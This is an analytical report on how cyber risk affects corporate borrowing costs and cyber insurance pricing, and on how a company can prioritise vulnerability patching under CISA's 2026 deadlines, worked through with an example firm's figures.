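| Jensen and Paine | 153 municipal ransomware attacks, 2013–2020 | No change for six months, then 12 to 17 less over two years |

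### Charges for weak security before a breach

All of these borrowers had already been attacked, but Moody's warned about organizations that are slow to patch their software, most of which won't have a serious attack this year. If lenders charged more for slow patching, companies that were later breached should have paid higher rates before the breach than similar companies did.

In the four years before they were breached, the companies in Binfarè's study paid an average of 179 basis points and the comparison companies paid 187, a difference small enough to be chance. Huang and Wang also found no significant difference in loan terms before the breaches. This suggests that banks couldn't pick out the companies that would be breached. It doesn't prove that banks ignored security, because some victims were probably unlucky rather than badly defended.

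Binfarè argues that banks hadn't been undercharging before the breaches, and that breached companies became riskier afterward. The evidence includes higher estimated chances of default and of another breach. But the paper also describes breaches as revealing long-standing flaws in how companies manage risk. If banks learned of those flaws only from the breach, they had charged too little for the earlier loans.

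#### The effect of breach-notification laws

Another study does find that companies pay more before any breach. Nishant Agarwal, Chandrani Chatterjee and Swetha Agarwal studied state laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. States passed these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare companies that were already covered with companies that were not, according to the University of Western Australia's *Data breach laws drive up private debt costs* (2024). Covered companies paid 39.79 basis points more, whether or not they had suffered a breach (*Impact of Data Breach Notification Laws on Private Debt Costs* (2024) gives the exact figure). This result is easily confused with Huang and Wang's estimate for breached companies, which Cybersecurity Dive reported as 39.85 basis points.

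| Result | Who paid more | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 39.85 basis points (Huang and Wang) | Companies after a reported breach | Similar companies without one |
| 30 to 40 (Binfarè) | Companies after a reported breach | Similar companies without one |
| 39.79 (University of Western Australia) | Companies under a notification law, breached or not | Companies without such a law |

The figure for notification laws seems too high. A law that makes companies disclose breaches should raise a typical borrower's interest rate much less than an actual breach would, because most companies won't have a breach during the life of a loan. In Binfarè's data, the chance of a first breach was about 0.3% a year. Banks may have charged more because of the risk of lawsuits, as the researchers suggest, but the timing of the laws may also have inflated the estimate. The Chicago Fed notes that most states passed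 their notification laws for public bodies between 2005 and 2008. If the laws for companies followed a similar timetable, many took effect just before or during a financial crisis that widened spreads everywhere, and comparing states that acted at different times may not fully remove that effect.

The study is more useful for showing which companies paid more. The increase was larger in industries prone to breaches and at companies with weak internal controls, and smaller at companies that invested in security or appointed a technology officer to the board. Lenders may therefore distinguish to some extent between companies with stronger and weaker cyberdefenses, though having a technology officer on the board is a much less direct indicator of security than a list of unpatched servers.

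#### Changes in a borrower's own risk

*Pricing cyber risks in credit markets*, by Choi, Degryse and Smedts, comes closest to testing the claim in the headlines. It covers 5,957 syndicated loans, which several lenders make together, to 1,714 US borrowers between 2012 and 2018. When a borrower's own cyber risk rose by one standard deviation, the spread on its loans rose by about 4 to 13 basis points. A rise in risk that large is roughly enough to move an average company into the riskiest sixth.

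Lasting differences between companies had no such effect. Suppose one company has always patched within a week and another has always taken three months. Based on these results, their banks would charge them the same rate, all else being equal, and would raise either company's rate only if its own measured risk rose. If the first company let its patching slip and its measured risk rose, its rate would rise even if it was still safer than the second.

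This partly contradicts the headlines, which implied that companies with weak defenses would pay more than companies with strong ones. It doesn't contradict what Moody's said about credit risk. The slow company may well be the riskier borrower, in which case its banks are charging it too little. If AI makes old flaws more dangerous, a company that patches at the same speed as before is getting riskier. Banks have charged for that kind of change, but they would have to notice it first.

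The risk measure that Choi and colleagues used may have hidden higher interest rates for companies with persistently weaker security. It scores a company higher when the risk section of its annual report is worded more like those of companies that later had a major breach. Lawyers tend to reuse a company's wording from year to year, so a lasting gap between two companies' scores may reflect their lawyers more than their security. A bank with a scan of both companies' networks could see differences that the score misses.

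*Cybersecurity Risk and Bank Loan Contracting* (Sheneman 2025) does find that companies with higher cyber risk pay more to borrow, especially where lenders face little competition. The link is weaker for borrowers with good IT. After successful attacks, the market prices of existing loans fell if the borrower had been high-risk beforehand and rose if it had been low-risk. Investors seem to have had some idea which companies were vulnerable, or at least to have learned from the attack which ones weren't.

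*Cybersecurity Risk and the Cost of Debt* also finds a link, using what US companies discussed with investors on earnings calls from 2002 to 2022. But highly digital companies were more exposed to cyber risk, and lenders might charge them more for reasons unrelated to that risk, such as because these companies have fewer buildings and machines to offer as collateral.

Lenders probably do charge some borrowers for cyber risk before a breach. Choi and colleagues' estimate of 4 to 13 basis points is the most usable because it compares each company with itself, which removes many of the differences that could mislead a comparison between companies. Their estimate is about a tenth to a third of what lenders have charged after a breach.

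### What could make lenders charge more

Choi and colleagues found that cyber risk affected the spread only when the lender arranging the loan had talked about its own cyber risk on calls with investors. Lenders that discussed the subject more also charged risky borrowers higher spreads and took smaller shares of their loans. If awareness explains the difference, higher spreads could quickly become common as more banks pay attention to cyber risk.

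According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), three quarters of the chief risk officers in a survey by the Institute of International Finance, a banking trade group, named cybersecurity as their top concern. European bank supervisors have also stopped treating serious cyber incidents as rare, extreme events. The Moody's warning may make lenders more likely to ask about patching, so its prediction could be partly self-fulfilling.

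Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?* that banks charged significantly wider spreads to companies near a recent natural disaster, particularly after heavy media coverage, and that the effect shrank over time. Banks might respond in the same way to a highly publicized AI-driven attack by charging the victim's whole industry more for a year or two, including companies with strong defenses.

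Better data could have a more lasting effect. A bank that buys security scans can compare a borrower's old flaws with those of similar companies and charge a higher rate for a gap that has existed for years. Companies can also volunteer information, and *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* examines whether disclosing security spending makes financing cheaper.

Competition among lenders can reduce the extra interest charged for weak security. A borrower with several banks to choose from can pick one that doesn't ask about patching, which would fit Sheneman's finding that the charge is larger where lenders compete less. Choi and colleagues also found a smaller charge on loans that included lenders other than banks, such as investment funds. They suggest that these lenders face looser regulation and are more used to risky borrowers. As these lenders gain market share,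 the charge could fall even while the risk grows.

Lenders can also respond by changing other loan terms instead of the interest rate. *Cyber risk and debt facilities considerations for lenders and borrowers* (2026), by the law firm Walker Morris, describes lenders beginning to seek terms specific to cyber incidents, though these aren't yet standardized. A company whose spread hasn't changed may still have accepted stricter conditions, so an analyst who looks only at the rate could miss part of the lender's response.

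### Cyber incidents and stressed credit markets

The OECD's *Cybersecurity and geopolitical risks in financial markets* gives a much larger number for high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade. The OECD divided its data into calm and stressed periods, based on expected swings in share prices, then divided each group by how many of the cyber incidents had hit banks.

In calm markets, spreads were only slightly wider when a larger share of incidents involved banks. Spreads were much wider in stressed markets, and widest when incidents were also concentrated at banks. In that case, the OECD's measure was more than 3 percentage points, up from roughly 0.6 in normal periods. The 0.6 is unlikely to be the full spread on high-yield bonds, which is usually several percentage points even in calm markets, so these figures don't show that risky companies' spreads become five times as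 wide.

The comparison also doesn't show that attacks on banks caused the increase. Most of the increase comes from market stress, which would have widened spreads anyway. There were also few stressed periods, and those with many attacks on banks may have been the worst ones for other reasons. For example, a war or a pandemic could frighten investors and encourage hackers at the same time. The OECD suggests that an attack that disrupts banks makes credit scarcer just when companies need it. That is plausible, but dividing the data into four groups can't test it.

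Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about any one company's security, because every high-yield borrower would pay the wider spread, including those with no unpatched flaws. A borrower can, however, control when it refinances. If it starts a year before a large loan is due, it can wait for better rates, whereas a company that has to replace the loan in a particular month must accept the rates available then.

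### The example company's interest bill

The example company owes $900 million. If it suffered a breach and its lenders added 40 basis points to the rate on all of that debt, it would pay an extra $3.6 million a year. If lenders reacted only to an increase in its own cyber risk, adding 4 to 13 basis points, it would pay an extra $0.36 million to $1.17 million a year.

| Reason for the wider spread | Basis points | Extra interest a year on $900 million |
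|---|---|---|
| Expected loss alone, after AI doubles the odds of an attack | 2.4 | $0.22 million |
| The company's own cyber risk rises by one standard deviation | 4 to 13 | $0.36 to $1.17 million |
| The company has suffered a breach | 40 | $3.6 million |

These amounts are small compared with the $58 million the attack would cost the company. At $3.6 million a year, the extra interest would take about 16 years to equal that loss. Binfarè followed companies for only about three years after the year of the breach. If the wider spread lasted four years, the company would pay about $14 million in extra interest, roughly a quarter of the loss from the attack.

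The extra interest would also build up gradually, because a wider spread usually applies only to new borrowing. If a third of the debt came due and was refinanced each year, the company would pay an extra $1.2 million in the first year, $2.4 million in the second and $3.6 million from the third. A company that had just refinanced all its debt for five years might pay nothing extra during that time, and its lenders might no longer be worried when it next refinanced.

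The interest rate on some loans changes sooner because the contract includes a table that ties the spread to the borrower's rating or leverage. Suppose the spread on the company's loans rises by 25 basis points when its debt exceeds 3.5 times earnings. The three-week stoppage raised its leverage from 3.0 to 3.95, so it would owe another $2.25 million a year in interest. This increase wouldn't depend on lenders' opinion of its cybersecurity, and a fire at its main factory that raised leverage by the same amount would have the same effect.

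Breaching a loan covenant could cost the company even more. If it had agreed to keep leverage below 4.0, a three-week stoppage would leave it just inside the limit. A 13-week stoppage, which took leverage to 7.0, would breach the covenant and might allow lenders to demand early repayment. They would probably agree to wait in return for a fee, a higher rate or more collateral, but the company would have to negotiate while weakened by the stoppage. For a borrower already close to its limits, a breach is a bigger danger than an extra 40 basis points.

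The company also has to pay interest on what it borrows to cover the cost of the attack. At a rate of 5.5%, interest on the $58 million would be about $3.2 million a year, nearly as much as the wider spread would add on all its older debt. An analyst comparing interest bills before and after an attack should separate the two, because lenders would charge the $3.2 million even if they considered the company no riskier than before.

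Cheaper loans are thus a minor benefit for a finance chief deciding how much to spend on patching. With a 4% yearly chance of a serious attack, the expected direct loss is about $2.3 million a year, around two to six times what the company might save by avoiding a rate increase of 4 to 13 basis points.

### The need for newer data

These estimates come from before criminals used AI agents. Huang and Wang's loan data end in 2016, Choi and colleagues' in 2018, and Jensen and Paine's attack data in 2020. The most recent sample, the earnings calls in *Cybersecurity Risk and the Cost of Debt*, ends in 2022. Even newly published work can use old loan data; the first version of Sheneman's 2025 paper dates from 2017.

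The penalty for a breach could have risen or fallen since then. Lenders might now charge more because they expect a breached company to be attacked again, and faster. Or they might charge less because breaches have become so common that they learn little from another one. Huang and Wang found that companies with a good reputation for IT paid a larger penalty, which suggests that banks react most when a breach surprises them.

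The material from 2025 and 2026 covers lenders' concerns and contract terms, but there seems to be no published estimate yet of how much weak patching adds to the interest rate on loans made in those years. A researcher could easily produce one by taking bonds issued since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and comparing borrowers that have many old known exploited vulnerabilities with borrowers that have few. The two groups would need similar ratings, industries, digital footprints and repayment dates. If the headlines are right, the group with more vulnerabilities should pay a wider spread, and the gap between the groups should be larger than it was for bonds issued in 2024.

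Moody's is well placed to estimate the change in the interest rate because it already has patching data on about 9,500 issuers, many of whose bonds trade publicly. A bank with a few hundred corporate borrowers could make a rougher estimate from its own loans, which would at least show whether its loan officers already charge higher rates for weak security without a policy to do so.

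## Counting cyber insurance and reading its price

Until someone makes that comparison on recent loans, cyber insurance is the nearest thing to a market price for the risk of being hacked. A borrower's policy also reduces how much lenders stand to lose, because a payout covers part of the damage.

### What a policy pays for

Most cyber policies combine first-party and third-party cover. First-party cover pays the company's own costs, such as investigators, data recovery and profit lost while systems are down. Third-party cover pays claims from others, such as customers whose data the attacker stole.

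The company bears the first part of any loss (the deductible), and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Many policies set lower caps, called sublimits, on particular kinds of loss. Policies usually cover lost profit only after a waiting period, often eight to 12 hours. For the example company, whose sales fall by 60% for three weeks, a 12-hour wait removes about $0.7 million from a $28 million claim for lost profit. The same wait would halve the claim of a company that was down for a single day.

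Exclusions are harder to assess in advance. Policies generally exclude war, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. Applying such a clause means establishing who was behind an attack, which can take years. Some policies also restrict cover for widespread events, in which one flaw or one failed supplier affects many companies. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that, according to American insurance regulators, standard policies often exclude or sharply limit cover for losses when employees are tricked into sending money.

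A slow patcher's policy is worth checking for a clause that reduces payouts for old flaws. Hinton (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* that Chubb, the largest US cyber insurer in 2025, has an endorsement that gives policyholders 45 days to patch a published flaw. After that, the policyholder bears a growing share of any loss that comes through the flaw. At the 87-day median, about 70% of known exploited flaws would still be open after 45 days. The borrowers in the October warning are therefore the most likely to have a payout reduced.

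A company can also lose money without being hacked. When attackers began exploiting PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the programming language behind many websites, some companies took systems offline as a precaution. *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Marsh Re found these shutdowns, rather than breaches, were driving the early losses. A policy that requires a break-in may pay nothing for losses from a precautionary shutdown.

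Insurers and brokers disagree about whether cyber cover is improving. An executive at the insurer Markel told S&P Global in June that cover was "broader than ever", while Snape (2026), in *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze*, warned that low premiums may hide exclusions and sublimits for businesses that depend on outside technology. Both can be true if a policy now covers supplier outages but caps the payout at a small amount. That sublimit is worth checking early because so many incidents at rated organizations now come through third parties.

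### The payout at the example company

Suppose the example company has a policy with a $5 million deductible and a $25 million limit. The three-week attack costs it $58 million. Even after the deductible and waiting period, the claim is well above the limit, so the insurer pays $25 million and the company bears the remaining $33 million.

| Situation | Net loss | EBITDA | Debt | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
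| Three-week stoppage, no insurance | $58m | $242m | $958m | 3.95 |
| Three weeks, full payout | $33m | $267m | $933m | 3.49 |
| Three weeks, payout halved because of an old flaw | $45.5m | $254.5m | $945.5m | 3.72 |
| 13-week stoppage, no insurance | $150m | $150m | $1,050m | 7.00 |
| 13 weeks, full payout | $125m | $175m | $1,025m | 5.86 |

The full payout lowers leverage to about 3.5, just low enough to avoid the higher loan rate that applies above that level. If the payout were $1 million smaller, the company would owe the extra interest. The calculation assumes that lenders count the payout as earnings. If they count it only as a reduction in debt, leverage is 3.86.

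After a 13-week stoppage, the policy makes much less difference. The insurer still pays $25 million, but that is now a sixth of the loss, and leverage stays far above the 4.0 limit the company had promised its lenders. A policy also wouldn't normally compensate the company for years of lower sales if 5% of its customers left for good.

Even a large enough payout can come too late. With $115 million of customer payments delayed, the company could run short of cash long before an insurer finishes examining its claim. Some insurers advance part of the money, but a borrower with $50 million in cash shouldn't rely on that. If the payout arrives after the lenders' next leverage test, the company may have to report leverage of 3.95 and explain that the payout is coming.

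Cyber insurance protects a borrower's credit best when the loss is moderate and well below the policy limit, and the borrower has enough cash to wait for the payout. It helps least when a company that already has a lot of debt has a long stoppage.

Payouts as large as $25 million are rare. In a study of 69,683 claims, half of those from large enterprises exceeded about $283,000 and only the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million, according to *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026). The "140 times" comes from Cyberwrite, which compared such claims with 26 documented attacks. Cyberwrite sells estimates of full economic losses, and well-documented attacks tend to be unusually bad ones, so the multiple is a poor guide to a typical shortfall. The comparison still shows why a lender should ask what the policy's limit is, not just whether the borrower is insured.

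### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The main figure in Recamara's September article, a fall of about 11% in cyber premiums in 2025, came from the insurance broker Lockton, and the explanation, competition among insurers, came from industry commentary. Moody's contributed the warning about attacks, including that AI could shorten a timeline of weeks to hours, though the headline also credited it with the finding that premiums were falling as AI attacks accelerated. A year earlier, Moody's had attributed cheaper cover to more competition and easing demand, according to *Cooling cyber re/insurance continues, but systemic risks and AI threats loom* (Araullo, 2025).

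Prices kept falling in 2026, but more slowly. In the last quarter of 2025, the broker Marsh's index of cyber insurance rates, meaning the price of a given amount of cover, fell 7% globally and 3% in the US (*Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, rates fell 4% globally, the thirteenth decline in a row, and were flat in the US (Hemenway, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, 2026).

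Marsh's UK cyber placement leader told S&P Global that rates there had fallen 7% on average but 19% for clients with revenue of £1 billion to £5 billion. A British company the size of the one in the example would be in that range.

Insurers reprice this risk every year, and they were offering discounts, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI has doubled the odds of an attack. At a 2% yearly chance of a serious attack, the insurer expects to pay an average of $0.5 million a year on the example company's $25 million limit, and at 4% it expects to pay $1 million. An insurer that believed the odds had doubled, and had priced the policy correctly beforehand, would want roughly twice as much for this part of the cover.

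### Why insurers were charging less

Competition explains much of the fall in cyber insurance rates. Hemenway reported that property insurance rates fell 10% in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as cyber rates. Marsh cited strong financial results, new entrants and ample capital across the commercial market. Insurers with money to deploy seem to have been cutting prices for most risks, so cheaper cyber cover doesn't necessarily mean they thought hacking had become less dangerous.

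Competition can't be the whole explanation, because rates for casualty insurance rose 1% in the same quarter, as large American lawsuits pushed up its cost. Insurers do charge more when losses are obvious enough, but cyber losses apparently weren't through mid-2026. Insurers told S&P Global that claims were manageable, and prices, which a wave of ransomware had driven up, were still above their pre-2019 level. Some of the best-known victims of 2025 were also uninsured or underinsured, so their losses never reached insurers' accounts.

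Better-defended clients are another possible reason. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* credits insurers' profits partly to faster detection, stricter security requirements and greater resilience among policyholders. Chubb's figures for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue only partly support this. Hinton reported that claims fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Multiplying the two gives a claims cost of about $440,000 per policy, a third more than the earlier $330,000.

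Insurers' loss ratio, or claims as a share of premiums, also worsened in the US, from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. Both more damaging attacks and cheaper insurance raise this ratio, so it doesn't show how much the danger grew. If claims had stayed the same and prices had fallen 8%, the ratio would have risen to about 53%. A 3% price cut would account for only about a third of the increase.

The third explanation, that prices lag losses, matters most for AI. Insurers set prices largely from past claims, and the full-year figures for 2025 predate Claude Mythos. Claims also arrive late. After the PHP2Shell patches came out, attackers made millions of attempts, but few claims followed. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the cyber insurer Coalition, wrote that this was normal because crashing a vulnerable server is easy but taking control of one can take weeks or months, and the claim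 comes only when the attacker steals data or demands a ransom. Lawsuits take longer still. AM Best, which rates insurers, saw signs in June that past claims might eventually cost more than insurers had allowed for, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

More recent data are consistent with a lag. Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Marsh's US and Canada cyber leader attributed "a significant number" to AI. But the PHP2Shell patches came out on 21 October, so that one episode may have inflated the October count, and two fortnights are too few to establish a trend.

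In December, S&P Global Ratings forecast that US rates could rise in the second half of 2027, while European prices would remain under pressure (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*). Earlier in the year, S&P had thought gradual increases more likely than a long period of underpricing followed by a sudden correction. Policies that renew in January 2027 will be among the first large groups that insurers have priced since PHP2Shell.

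Falling cyber insurance prices are weak evidence against the October warning. They suggest that AI had not caused a surge in insured losses by mid-2026, but they don't show what will happen once criminals have better models.

Insurance prices also leave out much of what concerns a lender. With a $25 million limit, the example company's insurer loses the same amount whether the stoppage lasts three weeks or 13, but only the longer one is likely to endanger the loans. The insurer can raise its price or refuse to renew after a year, while a bank may have lent for five years. Average rates cover only the companies that insurers accept. A borrower with hundreds of old flaws might pay far more than average or have no policy. Its own renewal quote, including any new exclusions, is more informative than the index.

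### Many claims from one flaw

Insurance works best when losses are unrelated. If an insurer covers 10,000 companies and each has an independent 2% chance of a claim each year, it expects about 200 claims a year and will very rarely see more than 250. Insurers also face accumulation risk, where one event causes many claims. If a single flaw lets attackers into a tenth of those companies, the insurer gets 1,000 claims at once, five years' worth.

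PHP2Shell is the kind of flaw insurers fear. PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites and is built into products whose owners may not know it is there, according to the risk analysis firm CyberCube (Howard, 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*). A systemic event could bring billions of dollars in claims, more than current risk models allow for, according to Jones (2026, *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell*). Global cyber insurance premiums total only about $16 billion a year.

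Moody's initially judged that a single concentrated loss was less likely because separate groups were exploiting the flaws, Actuarial Post reported. Hinton reported that the vulnerable servers run many versions of PHP, and that an exploit built for one fails on another. This variety supports Moody's assessment and gives insurers some protection, because attackers have to repeat much of the work.

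AI could erode that protection by speeding up the repeated work. The security training company OffSec said that researchers using AI had built working PHP2Shell exploits in a week, a job that once took a top team months. If criminals can adapt an exploit to each version that quickly, losses that would have been spread over a year could arrive in the same month. Moody's assessment, made within days of the patches, is a reasonable reading of how the attacks began, but it came too early to rule out losses arriving together in this way.

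A widespread attack would make a borrower's insurance less useful just when it was needed. Many policies include access to firms that investigate a break-in and restore systems, but those firms can run out of staff. Satter (2026) reported in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that overloaded response firms were already turning victims away in the autumn. If the example company waited two extra weeks for help, it would lose about another $18 million of profit, and its insurer would cover none of that loss because the claim had already reached the limit.

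The next renewal could be difficult too. *Pressures for cyber re/insurers in mature markets* (Jain, 2025) reports that insurers passed on about 44% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) in 2024. If reinsurers took heavy losses and pulled back, insurers would probably raise prices and reduce limits for everyone, including companies that had patched in time. A lender that requires cyber insurance for a five-year loan should consider what happens if the borrower can't buy the same cover in year three.

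### Cyber losses under other policies

Some attacks also lead to claims on ordinary property or liability policies that don't clearly cover or exclude cyberattacks. Insurers call this "silent cyber", and Recamara describes it as a growing problem because they didn't account for cyberattacks when pricing those policies. For example, if an attack on a factory's control system starts a fire, the property insurer may have to pay. AM Best expects some PHP2Shell losses to lead to claims on policies that cover company directors against lawsuits.

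Silent cover can be worth a great deal to a borrower, but it is unreliable. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion on its property insurance after the NotPetya malware crippled its computers in 2017. Western governments had blamed Russia for the attack, and Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that it was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in early 2024, more than six years after the attack. Merck could afford to wait that long, but a weaker borrower may not be able to, so an analyst assessing one should count only cover that a policy grants explicitly. Insurers have also been adding explicit cyber exclusions to property policies since NotPetya.

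## Choosing which weaknesses to fix first

Insurance pays for part of the damage after an attack, while fixing weaknesses makes an attack less likely or less costly. No company can fix every weakness, so its staff have to choose which to fix first. A large company may run software from hundreds of suppliers, and new flaws become public every day.

### The order of work

The experts TechTarget interviewed in October recommended starting with the basics: patching known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), removing unnecessary connections and limiting access privileges. For a company like the one in the example, a sensible order is:

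1. List every system that outsiders can reach from the Internet. Staff can't patch a server they don't know about.
2. Disconnect whatever doesn't need to be reachable. Switching off an abandoned website might take an hour, and it also disposes of any flaws that researchers find in it later.
3. Patch the KEVs on the remaining systems, beginning with those that criminals have used for ransomware.
4. Cut access privileges. An intruder with an employee's password can do whatever that employee can do.
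5. Divide the network, so that an intruder on a web server can't get to the payroll or the factory.
6. Test recovery by rebuilding an important system from backups on clean machines and timing it.

These steps can overlap. A firm should fix a login gateway vulnerability known to be used in ransomware attacks without waiting for a complete inventory, and some staff can test recovery from backups while others patch. Lenders may care most about the recovery test, because much of the financial damage depends on how long a stoppage lasts.

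For the fifth step, Moody's recommends a "zero trust" design, in which systems check every request for access, including those from inside the company's own network. Converting decades-old systems to this design can take years. Separating the network into a few zones is cruder but faster.

### CISA's new deadlines

CISA (2026) changed its deadlines on 10 June, so the 21-day deadline that Moody's cited in April is out of date. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 requires US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and lets them leave the least dangerous until the next major upgrade. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for government use. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, though CISA encourages them to.

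The deadline depends on the answers to four questions. Is the flaw on CISA's list? Can outsiders reach the system over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in? Does the flaw give them total or only partial control? CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the 16 possible combinations of answers in its guide *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

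| System and flaw | On CISA's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable, automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Reachable, not automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Reachable, automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Reachable, not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not reachable, automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 60 days |
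| Not reachable, automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not reachable, not automatable, total control | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Not reachable, not automatable, partial control | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Every KEV now has a deadline of 14 days or less, while the median at the issuers Moody's studied was 87 days.

The check for intruders is needed because a patch closes the way in but doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it. CISA's guidance recommends collecting evidence before patching, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Some of that evidence is in the computer's memory and disappears when the computer is switched off.

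CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for each flaw, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). An organization has to answer the fourth itself by working out which of its systems are reachable. This is another reason to start with the inventory.

Taking a system off the Internet extends the deadline for fixing any flaw that isn't on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that 76.7% of a system's flaws can move to a longer deadline when it is disconnected. By CERT/CC's table, the share should be close to 100%, because so few flaws are on CISA's list. Tenable may be counting only the flaws that can then wait for an upgrade. For a listed flaw, the deadline stays at three days if attackers can automate the attack and gain total control.

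The three-day deadline may be hard to meet. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA found only 1% of flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for an upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), describes the deadlines as "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive doesn't address flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA lists them.

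PHP2Shell had both problems at first. CISA then gave agencies until 29 October, eight days after the patches, to address the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

*Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies missed an earlier CISA deadline on cloud security. A borrower that says it has adopted CISA's deadlines may also miss them, so it should be able to say what share of its flaws it fixed on time.

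### Three ways to rank flaws

Many companies rank flaws by severity, using the 0-to-10 Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scores are easy to find and cover most published flaws, but the basic score measures how much harm a flaw could do, not whether anyone is exploiting it. CISA's directive moved agencies away from ranking by severity, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

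Prioritizing flaws that attackers have already used gives firms a much shorter list. Moody's reported that CISA added an average of 20 flaws a month to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, when about 4,000 flaws a month became public. But CISA can't list a flaw until attackers have used it, so the first victims get no warning.

The free Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) may give earlier notice by estimating the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. But it learns from past attacks, so it could underrate flaws that were too much trouble to exploit before AI made it easy.

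The three methods work well together. A company can treat fixing KEVs as compulsory, use predictions to order the rest, and use severity to break ties. None of them measures how important the affected system is to the business, so the company has to assess that itself.

### Five flaws at the example company

Suppose the example company has five unpatched flaws on a Monday morning.

| System | Severity | On CISA's list | Reachable from the Internet | Automatable | Control | CISA deadline |
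|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test server | 9.9 | No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| Old marketing website | 9.8 | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Remote-access gateway | 8.6 | Yes, for ransomware | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and a check |
| Online ordering system | 7.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Factory control computer | 6.5 | Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |

A team that ranks weaknesses by severity would fix the test server first, even though it holds nothing of value and outsiders can't reach it. CISA's rules put the gateway first and the test server last. They give the ordering system and the factory computer the same priority, although a stoppage at the factory would cost the company more.

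The security team can account for business importance by estimating the chance that an attacker will use each flaw in the next three months and multiplying that chance by the likely loss.

| System | Chance in three months | Loss if used | Expected loss | Rank by severity | Rank by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | 0.5% | $58m | $290,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Factory control computer | 0.15% | $40m | $60,000 | 5 | 2 |
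| Online ordering system | 0.2% | $20m | $40,000 | 4 | 3 |
| Old marketing website | 0.3% | $2m | $6,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Test server | 0.05% | $1m | $500 | 1 | 5 |

The factory computer moves from last to second, and the test server drops from first to last. The chances are guesses, so the middle of the ranking could easily change. If the factory computer's chance were half as high, the ordering system would rank above it. But the gateway would stay first even if its chance were several times lower.

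The marketing website ranks low because it is separate from the rest of the network. If an intruder could get from it to the company's main systems, the loss might be $58 million and the expected loss $174,000, which would put it second. The order of fixes also depends on how much effort each one takes. If nobody needs the website, the team can switch it off that morning before starting on the gateway.

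### Patching at once, testing first or shielding

The CrowdStrike failure at Delta showed that a faulty update can stop a business as thoroughly as an attacker can. Testing updates before installing them reduces that risk but leaves the flaws they fix open for longer.

Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of disrupting the example company's sales for a day, which would cost $1.3 million in lost profit. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of $13,000. If the risk of attack is spread evenly over the three months, waiting two weeks to test has an expected cost of about $45,000 at the gateway and $6,000 at the ordering system. The company should therefore patch the gateway immediately and test the ordering system's update first. Attacks on a newly published flaw may be concentrated in the first few days, which strengthens the case for patching quickly. Many companies compromise by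 updating a few machines first and keeping the old version ready in case something breaks.

Moody's cites the US standards agency NIST on why industrial systems, such as factory computers, are slow to patch. Updates need extensive testing, have to fit into planned maintenance, and can interrupt production. Older equipment may have no updates at all.

The company can shield such a machine in the meantime. It might allow connections from only one approved computer, turn off the vulnerable feature, or install a filter that blocks known attacks. FedRAMP lets cloud providers skip the full fix if shielding stops attackers from automating the attack or reaching the flaw from the Internet. A shield is more fragile than a patch because one careless firewall change can undo it. Each shield therefore needs an owner and an end date, such as the factory's next planned shutdown.

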